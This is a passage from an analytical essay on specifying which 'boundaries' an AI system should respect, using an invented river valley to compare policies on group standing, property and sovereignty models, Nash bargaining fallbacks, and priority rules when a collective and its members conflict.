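Each of the three members is consistent, but the majority positions are not, since a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the cut that follows from them. To avoid contradicting itself, the cooperative must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. It could vote only on the two conditions and then apply the rule, but it would then cut the water although two of the three members oppose the cut. So one can't always infer a group's judgment on a question from its members' judgments on that question.

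The best argument for giving such a group standing is that it can make promises and be held responsible for them. If the valley holds the cooperative to its contracts, it seems odd to let an AI tamper with how the cooperative makes decisions. But being able to act doesn't imply being able to suffer, and List and Pettit don't claim that it does. They hold that a group's rights should depend on the interests of individuals. Their theory supports listing the cooperative as a party the AI must deal with, but not the idea that its survival matters for its own sake.

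This policy also favours people who are already organised. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that women who accused the company of discrimination had too little in common to sue as one class, while the company defended itself as a single party. In the valley, the cooperative would have standing as a group, while downstream tenants who have never formed an association would have standing only as individuals.

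### A weight for every boundary

Another commenter in the debate under *Agent membranes* thought that a friendship, a family, a company, a neighbourhood and even a party each have a shared membrane, as strong as the participants' efforts to preserve it. The commenter proposed taking a weighted sum over all possible membranes, with individual humans getting most of the weight. This has two advantages: nothing loses all protection because somebody forgot to list it, and a half-formed group can get a small weight, whereas under the other policies it either counts or doesn't.

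The sum needs some restriction, though. As the two jars of pond life showed, a pair of well-sealed systems is itself well sealed, and so are larger combinations. If forty farmers live on separate islands and have no contact with one another, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible combinations of them. If each farmer's boundary is perfect, practically every combination passes the infiltration test. Even if each combination weighed only a billionth as much as a farmer, the combinations would outweigh the farmers by about 1,100 to 40. Couture's interaction share would remove these combinations, because the farmers don't interact.

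In the example of the cold, Mara's household has a cleaner boundary than Mara does, so weights based on boundary quality would rank the household above her. This suggests that the weighting won't favor individual humans by itself, although the commenter hoped it would.

Someone in the thread asked why we shouldn't simply hard-code humans. The commenter accepted hard-coding as a backstop, but asked about dogs and about people outside the protected group, such as those beyond a state's border. It seems that a better list could handle both cases by saying "every human being" instead of "every citizen" and by including dogs.

 

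The worry is stronger in practice, because the AI will recognise people through some register, and the fruit pickers who come to the valley for the harvest aren't on it. A sensible version would set the weight of a person by hand, apply it to anyone the AI has reason to think is there, and let the detection software propose weights only for everything else. Somebody would still have to choose those other weights, and the thread includes no method for that.

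### Living systems, whether or not they are agents

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* starts from living systems, which need not be agents. A specification can therefore protect a wetland without attributing aims to it. The same general rule covers human boundaries, so they don't need to be argued for as an exception.

Too many things are alive for a safe AI to protect every living system's boundaries. When a doctor gives Mara antibiotics, the drug kills billions of bacteria that were maintaining their membranes, and the orchard owners spray against moths. It is also hard to say which social systems are living. A criminal gang recruits, defends its territory and outlasts its founders, much as the cooperative does. A specification that counts every living system therefore needs either weights or a further test, and that test will mostly determine which boundaries the AI protects.

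### A family, a firm, a divided state and a wetland

Every policy gives standing to the individual members of a family. Many families have no settled way of forming a joint judgment, so they would not qualify as group agents, though a household that makes all its decisions together over Sunday dinner might. A policy that counts living systems gives the family itself standing either way. This can cause serious harm, because an AI that helps a woman leave a violent husband would be breaking up a system that has standing.

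A firm is the clearest case of a group that judges and acts. If only individuals count, the AI is allowed to break up a firm as long as it treats the staff, owners and customers fairly. If a group's protection depends on the quality of its boundary, a company whose staff all work from home would get less protection than a rival with a head office, which seems arbitrary.

A state's president and parliament might each claim to be in charge and give the army opposite orders. The state would then no longer form coherent judgments, so if standing depends on group agency, it would lose its standing when it is most exposed. A hostile neighbour could use an AI to stir up the division and then argue that there was no longer a state whose boundaries could be violated. Critch's approach handles this case better, because the border posts, tax offices and hospitals are still running and an outsider can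 still leave them alone. The individualist policy does too, because the citizens need the hospitals whoever wins.

The wetland has standing of its own only if the policy counts living systems or gives every boundary a weight. Under the other two policies, the specification protects the wetland for the sake of the town's wells, and perhaps for the animals that live in it.

### Rivers and forests with legal standing

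A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* suggests building AI systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects. The law has long treated companies as persons, and some countries now give legal standing to parts of nature. Tanasescu, who has written about Ecuador's example, counts over 500 rights-of-nature initiatives worldwide, at every level of law and stage of development.

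New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* recognises the Whanganui River as a living and indivisible whole, from the mountains to the sea, and declares it a legal person. Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land* compares this with the legal identity of a registered company, which is separate from that of its shareholders. It says the aim is to enable iwi (Māori tribes) to protect their ancestors, so the river's legal standing partly serves people who regard it as kin. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* lists the money in the settlement as NZ$80 million in redress, NZ$1 million to set up the legal framework and a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health.

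The Act defines the river broadly but gives it narrow powers. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* lists the Crown's diversion of the headwaters for hydroelectric power among the historical grievances. Yet the Act's section on its own limits leaves existing private property in the river and all rights to water unchanged, so the river became a legal person without gaining a right to its own water. Reynecke, a critic of the law, calls the framework "instrumentally hollow" and argues that legal personality sidestepped the Māori claim to power, property and sovereignty. An AI that only allocates water could reproduce the same problem, because standing for the wetland would change little if it included no claim to a flow.

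Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature a right to exist and to regenerate its life cycles. In 2021 the country's Constitutional Court applied this right to Los Cedros, a cloud forest where the government had licensed exploratory mining. The court ruled out mining inside the protected forest, and so adopted the boundary of an existing reserve. Verfassungsblog's *Are Rights of Nature Working?* (2024) reports that two groups at New York University's law school found that the ruling had been notably effective against mining but had done little to involve local communities, and that the forest's protection remained vulnerable.

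Results have been less encouraging in Colombia, where the Atrato River won rights in court in 2016, and in Bangladesh, where a 2019 decision made every river a legal person. Sentient Media's *Rights of Nature Laws Are Coming Up Against Legal Systems Designed for Destruction* describes a study of both cases by Dyke and co-authors. The courts did not specify how to put their decisions into practice, and the governments have largely failed to work this out.

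Few studies have measured how legal rights for nature affect ecosystems. IFLScience's *Mother Nature Has Legal Rights in Ecuador* notes that few cases have ecological data from before and after the legal change. Much of the research, including the studies reviewed in *The making of rights of nature* (Soliev, Pirscher and Schreiber, 2025), concerns how such laws arise. So there is decent evidence from one forest that legal standing can stop a particular intrusion, but very little on whether rivers with standing are healthier than rivers without it. An AI specification might enforce such rights better, since a verifier can reject a plan before anyone carries it out, but somebody must first write down what the river is entitled to.

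### Minds that people attribute to groups

One could also consider public opinion. In four experiments, Rai and Diermeier (2015) found in *Corporations are Cyborgs* that participants saw companies as able to have intentions but not to feel pain, and that companies therefore drew anger as villains but no sympathy as victims. However, Tang and Gray report in *Do Companies Think and Feel?* that people can attribute feelings to organisations too.

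In 2012 the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young reported that the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its members. They had 24 people rate how far each of 20 groups, from McDonald's to all Facebook users, has a mind of its own, meaning that it can plan, intend and think for itself. The same people rated the average member of each group. The two ratings had a correlation of −0.60 across the groups, and −0.71 in a second study with 18 people and 20 other groups.

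These correlations come from averages of very few people's answers. Young later co-wrote a paper showing by simulation that a pattern can appear in averages even when no single participant's answers fit it (McManus, Young and Sweetman, 2023).

Waytz and Young also ran experiments, which are better evidence of cause. They gave 62 people descriptions of student clubs and varied how close-knit each club sounded. On a seven-point scale, people rated the group mind of close-knit clubs at 4.48 and that of loose clubs at 3.15. They rated the minds of members at 5.43 in close-knit clubs and 6.05 in loose ones, so even in close-knit clubs they credited the members with more mind than the club. Cohesion lowered the ratings of individuals much more in an experiment with cartoon fish. Its 25 viewers gave the average fish 2.52 when the school swam together and 5.16 when the group was disorderly.

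Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in the crowd*, found something similar with drawings of sea creatures. They asked 157 commuters at a Boston station how much mind one creature had, on a scale from 0 to 4. It scored 1.47 when shown with four others of its own species and 1.91 when shown with four of another species.

*Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) is the most useful follow-up on the question of standing, because it measured the capacity to act separately from the capacity to feel. In the study, 117 students in Tokyo read about a university club and a food company, each described as either close-knit or loose. Members of the club were rated less able to act when it was described as close-knit, and this difference in description accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in those ratings that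 other factors left unexplained. For the company's members the figure was 3 per cent, which could be chance (p = 0.068). Ratings of the capacity to feel did not fall detectably for the members of either group. People who see a group as a unit seem to think its members are less able to act, but not less able to feel.

Wording can also affect how much people think a group can feel and how much sympathy they have for it. In *The Paradox of Group Mind* (2017), Cooley, Payne and colleagues told some of their 249 participants about an accounting company comprised of 15 people, and others about 15 people who compose the company. On a scale from −10 to 10, ratings of capacity to feel averaged 2.67 with the first wording and 7.53 with the second, compared with 6.56 for a single employee. In a later experiment, a similar change of wording raised sympathy after a ruinous hacking attack from 72 to 85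 out of 100. *Linguistic framing effects in business and refugee aid contexts* (Garinther and Arrow, 2022) found largely the same effect when students judged a firm, but only limited evidence of it for refugees.

These experiments can't settle who has standing. The fifteen accountants are the same people under either description, so whatever standing they have can't depend on word order. People have also attributed less mind to women, minorities and children while denying them rights, and those judgments were no evidence that the denial was right. The experiments are more useful as a warning about how reviewers may read the specification. If an entry reads "the cooperative (forty farms)", reviewers may give less thought to the farmers' own decisions than if it reads "the farmers who make up the cooperative". Listing the members beside the group may help and adds only one line.

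### Entries for the river valley

The table gives the valley's entries under three of the policies. The weights are invented, for a valley with 500 people in 170 households.

| System | Only individuals count | Groups that judge and act count too | Every boundary has a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person, including harvest workers | Standing | Standing | 1 |
| Each household | A clause for its members' sake | The same clause, or standing if it has a shared way of deciding | 0.1 |
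| The farmers who make up the cooperative, as a group | A clause on ballots and accounts, for the members' sake | Standing | 1 |
| The town | A clause on its council and services, for the residents' sake | Standing | 5 |
| The province | A clause on its courts and river law, for the residents' sake | Standing, while its government can reach decisions | 20 |
| The wetland | A clause for the wells, and perhaps standing for its animals | The same | 1 |

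With these weights, persons account for 500 of the 544 points (92 per cent). Whether AI systems such as the cooperative's bargaining agent belong in the table is a separate decision.

Mara's entry is the same on every list, but her household's entry varies. The household has standing as a group only if its three members have some regular way of deciding together, which the AI can't learn from a water meter. The wetland has its own entry only in the last column, where it has the same weight as one harvest worker. A writer who thinks this weight is too low can raise it, or can follow Ecuador in adding a right to regenerate and specify a minimum water flow so that the AI can check whether that right is respected.

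## Deciding what each boundary covers: what sovereignty and property models get right and wrong

Mara has standing under every policy, but an entry that reads "Mara" doesn't specify whether the AI should protect only her body or also her garden and her household's two units of water. The law offers two familiar models for such questions, an owner's property and a state's sovereignty. A specification writer can borrow a good deal from both, but taking either literally leads to serious mistakes. What the boundaries cover also affects how much water people end up with, even if everyone respects every boundary.

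### What each side can walk away to

Theories of bargaining usually start from a fallback point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. The standard axioms of utility don't supply one, because they leave the zero of each person's scale arbitrary, like zero degrees Celsius. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* proposes that boundaries can supply one. A fallback stays fixed only if something protects it from what happens during the talks. For example, if you threaten someone in a business negotiation, they may have you arrested, which leaves you worse off than if you had simply failed to agree. For many people, the protected place is home. Customs such as minding one's own business let people break off the talks, go home and carry on as before.

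Suppose the cooperative and the town must agree on how to share 100 units of water, and each values every unit equally. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. If the cooperative gets c units and the town gets t, with fallbacks d_c and d_t, they maximise

$$(c - d_c)(t - d_t), \quad \text{where } c + t = 100.$$

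The answer is c = (100 + d_c − d_t)/2, so each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains of the 100 after both fallbacks are subtracted. If failing to agree would keep the main gate shut and leave both sides with nothing, both fallbacks are 0 and the agreement gives each side 50.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 units come from a spring that the specification places inside the cooperative's boundary. The cooperative can use the spring without anyone's agreement, so the fallback point is (40, 0). The remaining 60 units are open to bargaining, and the cooperative ends up with 40 + 30 = 70.

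| Whose boundary contains the spring? | Fallback point (cooperative, town) | Cooperative gets | Town gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | (0, 0) | 50 | 50 |
| The cooperative's | (40, 0) | 70 | 30 |
| The town's | (0, 40) | 30 | 70 |

Moving the line from one side of the spring to the other changes who gets 40 units of water, although the rainfall and everyone's needs stay the same.

Threats have a similar effect. Suppose nobody owns the spring, but the cooperative could let pesticide run into the town's wells, causing damage the town values at 20 units. The fallback point becomes (0, −20) and the split becomes 60 and 40, even if no pesticide ever reaches a well. This gives people a real incentive to make threats. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), Richard Ngo complains that mainstream bargaining theory hasn't accounted for that incentive, which seems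 a little unfair to Nash, who wrote about the problem of changeable fallbacks in 1953. If the AI reliably keeps pesticide out of the wells, the cooperative can't carry out its threat and the split goes back to 50 and 50.

To find the fallback, Critch would look at existing protections, first asking whether a physical barrier is strong enough for the parties to disengage. If not, the next question is whether a social convention protects a boundary. If there is no such convention, the third question is whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on. In the valley, a fence around the spring keeps out people but not a neighbour's pump, so the spring's protection depends mostly on convention and law. The third question is the least reliable, because anyone can claim to know what other people would have agreed to.

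A commenter on Critch's post argues that there is no fallback that nearly everyone would accept. Someone who believes that heretics must suffer will reject any arrangement in which an AI leaves heretics alone, and heretics will reject any arrangement in which it doesn't. If the belief is central to who that person is, imagining themselves in someone else's position won't change it. The objection does rule out a fallback that everyone endorses, but the commenter's own remedy is to give each person a meaningful say over which preferences about them an AI adopts, which is close to putting a boundary around each person. A fallback needs to protect people more than it needs unanimous approval, even though zealots will object to that protection.

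### A default answer to "who decides here?"

*Property and Sovereignty* (Ripstein, 2017) argues that property and sovereignty have a common core. An owner and a state can both tell others that some question is not theirs to decide, and this authority doesn't depend on how well the owner or state decides it. You own your house because you acquired it from someone who owned it, whether or not you look after it better than anyone else would.

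This greatly simplifies the AI's job, because it can leave Mara's garden alone without judging whether roses are a good use of water. Mara can also make plans, because she doesn't lose control of the garden when somebody thinks of a better use for it.

People often respect such lines even where no police officer will enforce them. *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), by the economist David Friedman, explains this with Schelling points, outcomes that people settle on because each expects the other to see them as special. In Friedman's later *A Positive Account of Rights*, two bank robbers must divide their loot before the police arrive. Each thinks he did more than half the work, but they split it evenly because no other division stands out to both. Two farmers in a dispute over land can settle on a stream between their farms as the border for the same reason.

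Friedman also imagines a neighbour who threatens to dump his trash over your fence every week unless you pay him five dollars. Clearing up the trash or going to court would cost you more, but Friedman predicts that you will refuse and fight. You both recognise paying nothing as a limit, but once you pay five dollars, nothing obvious stops the neighbour from asking for ten. This makes your refusal believable, and a neighbour who expects it has little reason to make the demand.

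If this is right, an AI should generally prefer boundaries that people already recognise to ones it calculates to be optimal. Moving the border between two orchards each week to follow soil moisture might waste less water, but neither owner could tell when the other had crossed it. Friedman expects violent conflict to be especially likely between cultures that classify things differently, and an AI could easily differ from people in this way. It might treat diverting one per cent of a farm's water as negligible, while the farmer sees it as the first of many demands.

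Friedman illustrates the limits of such lines with nineteenth-century whalers. They had efficient rules for who got a whale that one ship had harpooned and another brought in, but no rule to limit the total catch, and they hunted one species after another to near extinction. Any two captains could benefit from a rule about sharing a whale, whereas a limit on the catch would have worked only if almost everyone kept to it. Similarly, the cooperative and the town could respect each other's lines perfectly and still leave the wetland dry. The lines also don't have to be fair. In *Constitutional Contract*, the economist James Buchanan tries to explain how property rights could emerge from self-interested behaviour without assuming that people start out equal.

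### A working boundary around a firm

Company law offers a well-tested example of a boundary around a collective. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) uses the term entity shielding for the protection of a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors. The paper argues that this matters more than limited liability, which most histories of the firm emphasise and which protects the owners' personal assets from the firm's creditors.

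Suppose the cooperative buys a pump on credit, and one orchard owner has a personal loan that he can't repay. What his lender can do depends on the degree of shielding:

- With weak shielding, as in an ordinary partnership, the lender can make a claim on the pump, but the cooperative's own creditors come first.
- With strong shielding, as in a business corporation, the lender can take over the orchard owner's stake but can't force the cooperative to sell the pump.
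- With complete shielding, as in a charitable trust, the lender has no claim on the pump at all.

Hansmann and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a medieval merchant who is a partner in a cloth workshop in Florence, a trading firm in Bruges and a bank in Rome. Without entity shielding, anyone who sells wool to the workshop on credit has to worry about the bank and the trading firm, because their creditors could claim the merchant's share of the workshop. Entity shielding allows the seller to concentrate on the workshop. The boundary lets outsiders deal with a group without investigating the affairs of everyone in it.

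The owners could hardly create this boundary by contract. Each would have to persuade his personal lenders to waive their claims on the firm. He alone would then pay a higher rate of interest on his personal loans, while all the owners would share the benefit. Each would be tempted not to get the waiver, and the others would struggle to check whether he had. The law solves the problem by binding the lenders without their consent. The AI can't learn about this part of the cooperative's boundary by watching the pump, because it is a rule about what outsiders may claim from the firm.

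The rule also works only if people can tell the firm's assets from the owners', as Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire point out in *Evolution of Organizations*. If the farmers use their own tractors to clear the canal and keep no records, neither a court nor an AI can determine which tractors to protect.

A boundary that is good at keeping creditors out can also trap members. When members can't withdraw their share, they lose their main threat against whoever controls the group, which Hansmann and colleagues count among the drawbacks of strong shielding. Their example of the Roman family is more extreme. The family met Hansmann and colleagues' definition of a complete entity because outsiders had no claim on its property unless they had dealt with someone acting for it. But its oldest living male formally owned everything that his children and slaves acquired. An AI that protected only this boundary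 would have benefited him without helping the slaves.

Entity shielding also covers much less than the phrase "the firm's boundary" suggests. It keeps creditors from taking the cooperative's pump, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading the cooperative's messages or tampering with its votes, so protections against those harms need separate entries.

### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

"Mara has a right to her water" can mean several things. In 1913 the legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld argued that lawyers use "right" for four relations, each between two parties. *An Introduction to the Modern Philosophy of Property*, a casebook chapter, reprints his analysis. The table applies his analysis to invented rules for the valley.

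| Relation | Meaning | The other party's position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else must do something, or refrain from it | A duty | The town must not close the household's tap |
| Liberty (Hohfeld's "privilege") | The holder has no duty to refrain | No claim that the holder refrain | Mara may fill a bucket from the river |
| Power | The holder can change the legal position | A liability to have it changed | The cooperative can reassign canal water by vote |
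| Immunity | Someone else can't change the holder's legal position | No power to change it | The cooperative can't vote away Mara's garden |

Hohfeld insisted that having one of these doesn't imply having another. Mara's liberty to fill her bucket doesn't oblige anyone to leave water in the river. If the AI sends all the water to the orchards upstream, it breaches no duty to her unless she also has a claim. A specification that requires the AI to respect her "right to river water" leaves open whether it may empty the river first.

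The same analysis helps with the vote that sent the household's two units to the orchards. If the household has an immunity against such votes, this one had no legal effect, and the AI can deliver the water to Mara without overriding a valid decision. If the household has only a claim against outsiders, the vote took effect, and the AI faces a conflict between a valid decision and Mara's need for water. The AI can't tell which case applies from the statement that the two units "belong to" the household.

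A person can also have the legal power to do something without being at liberty to do it. A landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z can still make a valid sale to Z, but he owes Y a duty not to. So confirming that a transfer of water is legally valid doesn't show that the person who made it was free to do so.

Ordinary ownership has many such complications. Schmidtz (2018), in *Property*, notes that easements, covenants, nuisance laws and zoning have always limited property in practice, although the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone described it as "sole and despotic dominion". If the cooperative has an easement to run its canal through Mara's garden, an AI that guards her fence against everyone will keep out the repair crew. Cole and Grossman (2002), in *The Meaning of Property Rights*, found that economists define property rights inconsistently, and sometimes in ways that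 conflict with the legal meaning.

Some philosophers object that treating property as a bundle of separate relations misses what unifies it. Ripstein argues that when Mara sells her garden, everyone else owes the new owner the same duty to keep off, and nobody has to reconsider each relation on its merits. This seems right, and it's convenient for software because the writers can use Hohfeld's four relations to draw up the entries, then attach them to the garden so that a sale changes only the owner's name.

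### Why a state doesn't own its people

Ripstein's main point is that owners and states have different kinds of authority. An owner may use property for any purpose, within limits the law sets from outside, while a state may act only on behalf of its people. Mara doesn't abuse her position as owner if she lets her garden go to weeds, but a provincial minister who diverts the river to his own estate abuses his office, which we call corruption. States can also impose positive duties, such as paying taxes, whereas an owner can only permit or forbid others to use what he owns.

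A state therefore doesn't own its subjects. In Ripstein's words, "although they are in its charge, it is not in charge of them". He traces the opposite view to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who treated the sovereign as the owner of a territory and its inhabitants, and so thought sovereignty could be transferred like property. He finds another version in the twentieth-century German theorist Carl Schmitt, who held that no standard governs the sovereign's decision about what counts as an emergency or an enemy.

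This error would be easy to write into a specification. Because residents live inside a province's borders, a writer might list them among its resources, along with its reservoirs. An AI that helped a family emigrate would then count as removing part of the province. The province's entry should cover its courts, river law and other public functions, and each resident should have a separate entry.

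Ripstein doesn't think a state owns its territory either, and describes the territory as more like the state's body. He points out that people commonly accept defensive war to protect territory, but not potentially lethal force to protect mere property.

Treating owners like public officials would be just as much of a mistake. A tradition running from Thomas Aquinas to the legal philosopher John Finnis regards owners as stewards who hold things so that someone will look after them. An AI that took this literally would inspect how every household used its water and could take Mara's share because she spends it on roses. Ripstein replies that owners may neglect or even destroy what they own.

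Water rights are an awkward case for him, because in much of the western United States they can lapse if the holder stops putting the water to beneficial use. He can answer that a legislature imposes this condition for public reasons, and that it isn't part of ownership itself. The AI needs to know about the condition whether or not he is right.

If the AI judges whether the province is acting for its people, it takes on the role of a supreme court, which nobody appointed it to do. A safer rule is for the AI to check that an order came through the proper procedure and leave the courts to judge its purpose. Under this rule, some corrupt orders will get through until a court strikes them down.

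### Lines that no instrument can find

Suppose a soap factory pollutes both the river and the air next to a farm. Friedman writes that if the courts recognise property in water but not in air, the farmer will treat the river pollution as aggression and fight it, but will put up with the smoke or try to pay the factory to stop. The AI could measure the smoke precisely and still not know whether it violates the farmer's boundary, because that depends on which property rights the courts recognise.

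A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* says that property and the sovereignty of communities vary widely with culture, custom and local law. They also change over time. The economist Harold Demsetz linked the development of private land rights among the Indians of Labrador to the growth of the commercial fur trade, which made overhunting a more serious problem.

It is unclear whether law or custom sets the boundaries of property. Crawford (2022) observes that lawyers tend to see property as the deliberate product of courts and legislatures, and to reject the idea that it grew spontaneously out of custom. The answer matters when law and custom disagree. Friedman cites the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that neighbours in Shasta County, California, often followed their own norms on straying animals and the cost of fences instead of the law. An AI that had read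 only the statutes would enforce rules that few people there used.

Some boundaries depend much less on convention. I can move my arm by deciding to, while you would have to use force or threats to move it, so Friedman calls my body my "natural property". He extends the idea to a gun that only I know how to find and, to some extent, to land that I know better than an intruder does. This suggests, as a rough rule, that measurements of infiltration may help specification writers locate the boundary of a body, but that entries further from the body need more support from a document or a known custom.

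The rule also partly answers a commenter who wanted Critch to explain when an AI should disregard a spurious boundary, such as most software patents or a badly drawn national border. Under the rule, an AI can ignore a boundary that somebody has simply announced, but it can't safely ignore a national border just because it considers the border badly drawn. Bad laws will also give some bad boundaries valid documents.

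Even a well-documented boundary may fail to protect what matters. Suppose the cooperative has a valid deed to the spring, but the town digs a well on its own land and draws off 20 of the spring's 40 units. The fallback point changes from (40, 0) to (20, 20), and the Nash split goes from 70 and 30 back to 50 and 50. The town has removed the deed's entire bargaining advantage without entering the cooperative's land. A specification that gives the cooperative ownership of the spring protects its fallback only if it also limits pumping nearby.

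In *BATNAs in negotiation*, Sebenius criticises the common description of a party's "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" (BATNA) as independent of the other side, because in many bargaining relationships each side's BATNA depends on the other.

Data fit the property model even less well. Only one person can drink a given unit of water, but any number of people can use the same record. The household's meter readings show when the family is away, and the cooperative and the AI can each hold a copy without taking anything out of the house. It is more useful to specify who may see the readings, and for what purpose, than to ask who owns them. Critch's examples of social boundaries include similar restrictions on information, such as a custom of not discussing one's love life with colleagues. This custom limits what reaches the workplace without making anyone the owner of the information.

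### Listing what each boundary covers

For each system with standing, the writers can list what may enter, what may leave, which resources the boundary protects, and which decisions belong to the system. Each entry should have a source. Some entries for the valley might look like this.

| System | Type | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Input | Food, drink and medicine that she chooses to take | Her body and the law on consent |
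| Household | Output | Meter readings, to the cooperative, for billing only | Supply contract |
| Household | Resource | Two units of water a season | Cooperative's rules |
| Cooperative | Resource | The spring, with a limit on pumping nearby | Title deed and provincial water law |
| Cooperative | Resource | The pump, protected from members' personal creditors | Purchase contract and company law |
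| Cooperative | Decision | How to divide canal water among members | Cooperative's rules |
| Province | Decision | River law, made for public purposes | Constitution |
| Wetland | Input | A minimum summer flow | The specification writers' own choice |

The AI can use an entry's source to work out what could change the entry. A sale can transfer the spring, and a vote can amend the cooperative's rules, but neither can change the boundary at Mara's skin. Reviewers can also use the sources to see which entries are the writers' own choices, as with the wetland, and those entries deserve the closest look. If nobody can find a source for an entry, the writers should openly adopt it as their own choice or delete it.

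Many entries also need a quantity. The commenter on Dalrymple's dialogue asks how much of a toxin one person can feed another before it becomes a violation, since the carbon dioxide in everyone's breath is presumably acceptable and a large dose of alcohol may not be. No general theory of boundaries sets that limit, but a public health standard might, and it would then be the entry's source.

How a payment is calculated can matter as much as its amount. Ngo compares income tax with a tax on the value of land, for a group that uses no money internally. Income tax takes a share of the money that comes in across the group's boundary, so the group can pay less by becoming more self-sufficient. The group owes land tax even if no money comes in, so it has to keep earning money from outside. Similarly, Mara's household can save money by collecting rain if it pays for water per unit, but not if it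 pays a fixed charge on its land. Both kinds of payment are outputs of the household, but an entry that reads "water charges" wouldn't show which kind it pays.

Finally, the writers should state who must respect each entry, and then look for anything that appears on more than one list. The household's two units are on its own list of resources, but they are also part of the canal water that the cooperative has the power to divide. If the cooperative's rules settle whether a vote can take a household's last two units, the writers can correct one of the entries. Otherwise, both entries stand, and the AI needs a priority rule.

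## Ranking boundaries when a group and its members conflict

A priority rule must specify which boundary gives way and how far the AI may go to protect the other one. Ranking Mara's boundary above her household's could mean refusing to help the household act against her, or forcibly entering the home to protect her.

### Three ways to conflict

Protecting a group's boundary can protect those who harm its members. Suppose Mara's brother locks her in the house and takes her phone. An AI that keeps outsiders away from the household helps him confine her. Similarly, a government that jails its critics can complain that foreign pressure violates its sovereignty.

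A member's boundary can also block something that protects everyone else. If Mara has typhoid and wants to work at the town well, a quarantine overrides her decision about where to go, yet few people would want the AI to help her evade it. A compulsory levy to repair the canal overrides her decision about her money. The Siracusa Principles, which international lawyers drew up in 1984, are a reasonable standard for such cases. They allow a state to restrict a right only if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is no harsher than necessary. The last condition is difficult to judge. New York's health authorities confined Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without symptoms, for about 26 years in total, while many other known carriers stayed free.

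In the third conflict, which is the hardest to detect, a collective can gain power by wearing down its members' capacity to decide. The cooperative might stop publishing its accounts, hold its meetings during the harvest and let its bargaining AI fill in everyone's ballot. No single step overrides anybody, and the members may approve of each one. The cult in Kulveit's example is an extreme case. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he hopes for a formalism that could also describe a group being kind to its members, and he adds in reply to a reader that the higher level need not be the more powerful one. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, contains its members but has very little power over them. So a group's place in the nesting is a poor guide to how much its members need protection from it.

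### Five priority rules

| Rule | Mara's brother locks her in | Mara has typhoid | The cooperative wears down its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons always come first | The AI sides with Mara | The AI sides with Mara, and other people fall ill | The AI sides with the members, if it notices |
| No interference inside a collective | The AI stays out | The town enforces the quarantine | The AI stays out |
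| Least weighted total of violations | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights and on how many people she might infect | Depends on how the AI scores slow changes |
| The smallest competent level decides | The household decides, unless someone finds it unfit | The town decides, since a household can't stop an epidemic | The cooperative decides |
| A collective has protection only while members can leave | The household loses its protection | The town loses its protection, since a quarantine stops people leaving | The cooperative keeps its protection, at least on paper |

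A "persons first" rule settles conflicts between a person and a collective's own interests, but many collective measures protect one person from another, such as those that protect a shared well for the people who drink from it. The rule works better with a short list of protections that no collective may override, such as access to drinking water.

Non-interference is the easiest rule to verify, and the United Nations Charter has a version of it for matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. It also helps prevent mistaken interventions, since an AI that sees only a household's meter readings could easily mistake a family illness for captivity. But the rule protects whoever has the most power inside each boundary.

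Subsidiarity is the rule that the smallest competent level decides. In areas where the European Union doesn't have exclusive powers, it acts only if member states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves. Somebody has to judge whether they can. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object to a proposed law on these grounds, the European Commission must review it. The Commission may then keep the proposal, as it did with its plan for a European public prosecutor in 2013. If an AI's specification includes the rule without naming who judges competence, that judgment is left to the AI.

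### Mara behind a locked door

The weighted total needs numbers, so suppose that Mara's confinement counts as a violation of size 1, and that the AI could open the house's electronic lock and send someone in, which would violate the household's boundary by 4. If a violation against a person has weight 1 and one against a household has weight w, doing nothing leaves a total of 1 and entry leaves 4w. The AI enters only if

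$$4w < 1, \quad \text{that is, } w < 0.25.$$

At a household weight of 0.1, entry scores 0.4 and the AI goes in.

Now suppose that the cooperative has promised its members that nobody will enter their homes, and that the province reserves forced entry for its police. If the household, cooperative and province each have a weight of 0.1 and each suffer a violation of 4, entry scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The AI leaves Mara where she is because the three collectives' combined score outweighs hers, although her situation and the lock have not changed.

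The result is worse for Mara with the weights from the earlier table for the valley, which gave the household 0.1, the cooperative 1 and the province 20. Entry then scores 4 × 21.1 = 84.4. Persons had 92 per cent of the total weight in that table, but this doesn't help her because she is the only person on her side of the sum.

The calculation is also easy to manipulate. If the household's weight starts at 0.1, Mara's brother could keep rescuers out of the house by enrolling the family in two clubs that count as collectives and object to intrusions on members. One remedy is to count an intrusion only against the innermost collective whose boundary it crosses, which brings the score back to 0.4. An outer collective should add to the total only if it suffers separate damage, as the cooperative would if the AI copied its accounts on the way in.

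A specification that compares only entry with inaction leaves out milder options. For example, if the AI can pass a message from Mara to the provincial police, with a harm of 0.5 to the household and none to anyone else, that option scores 0.05.

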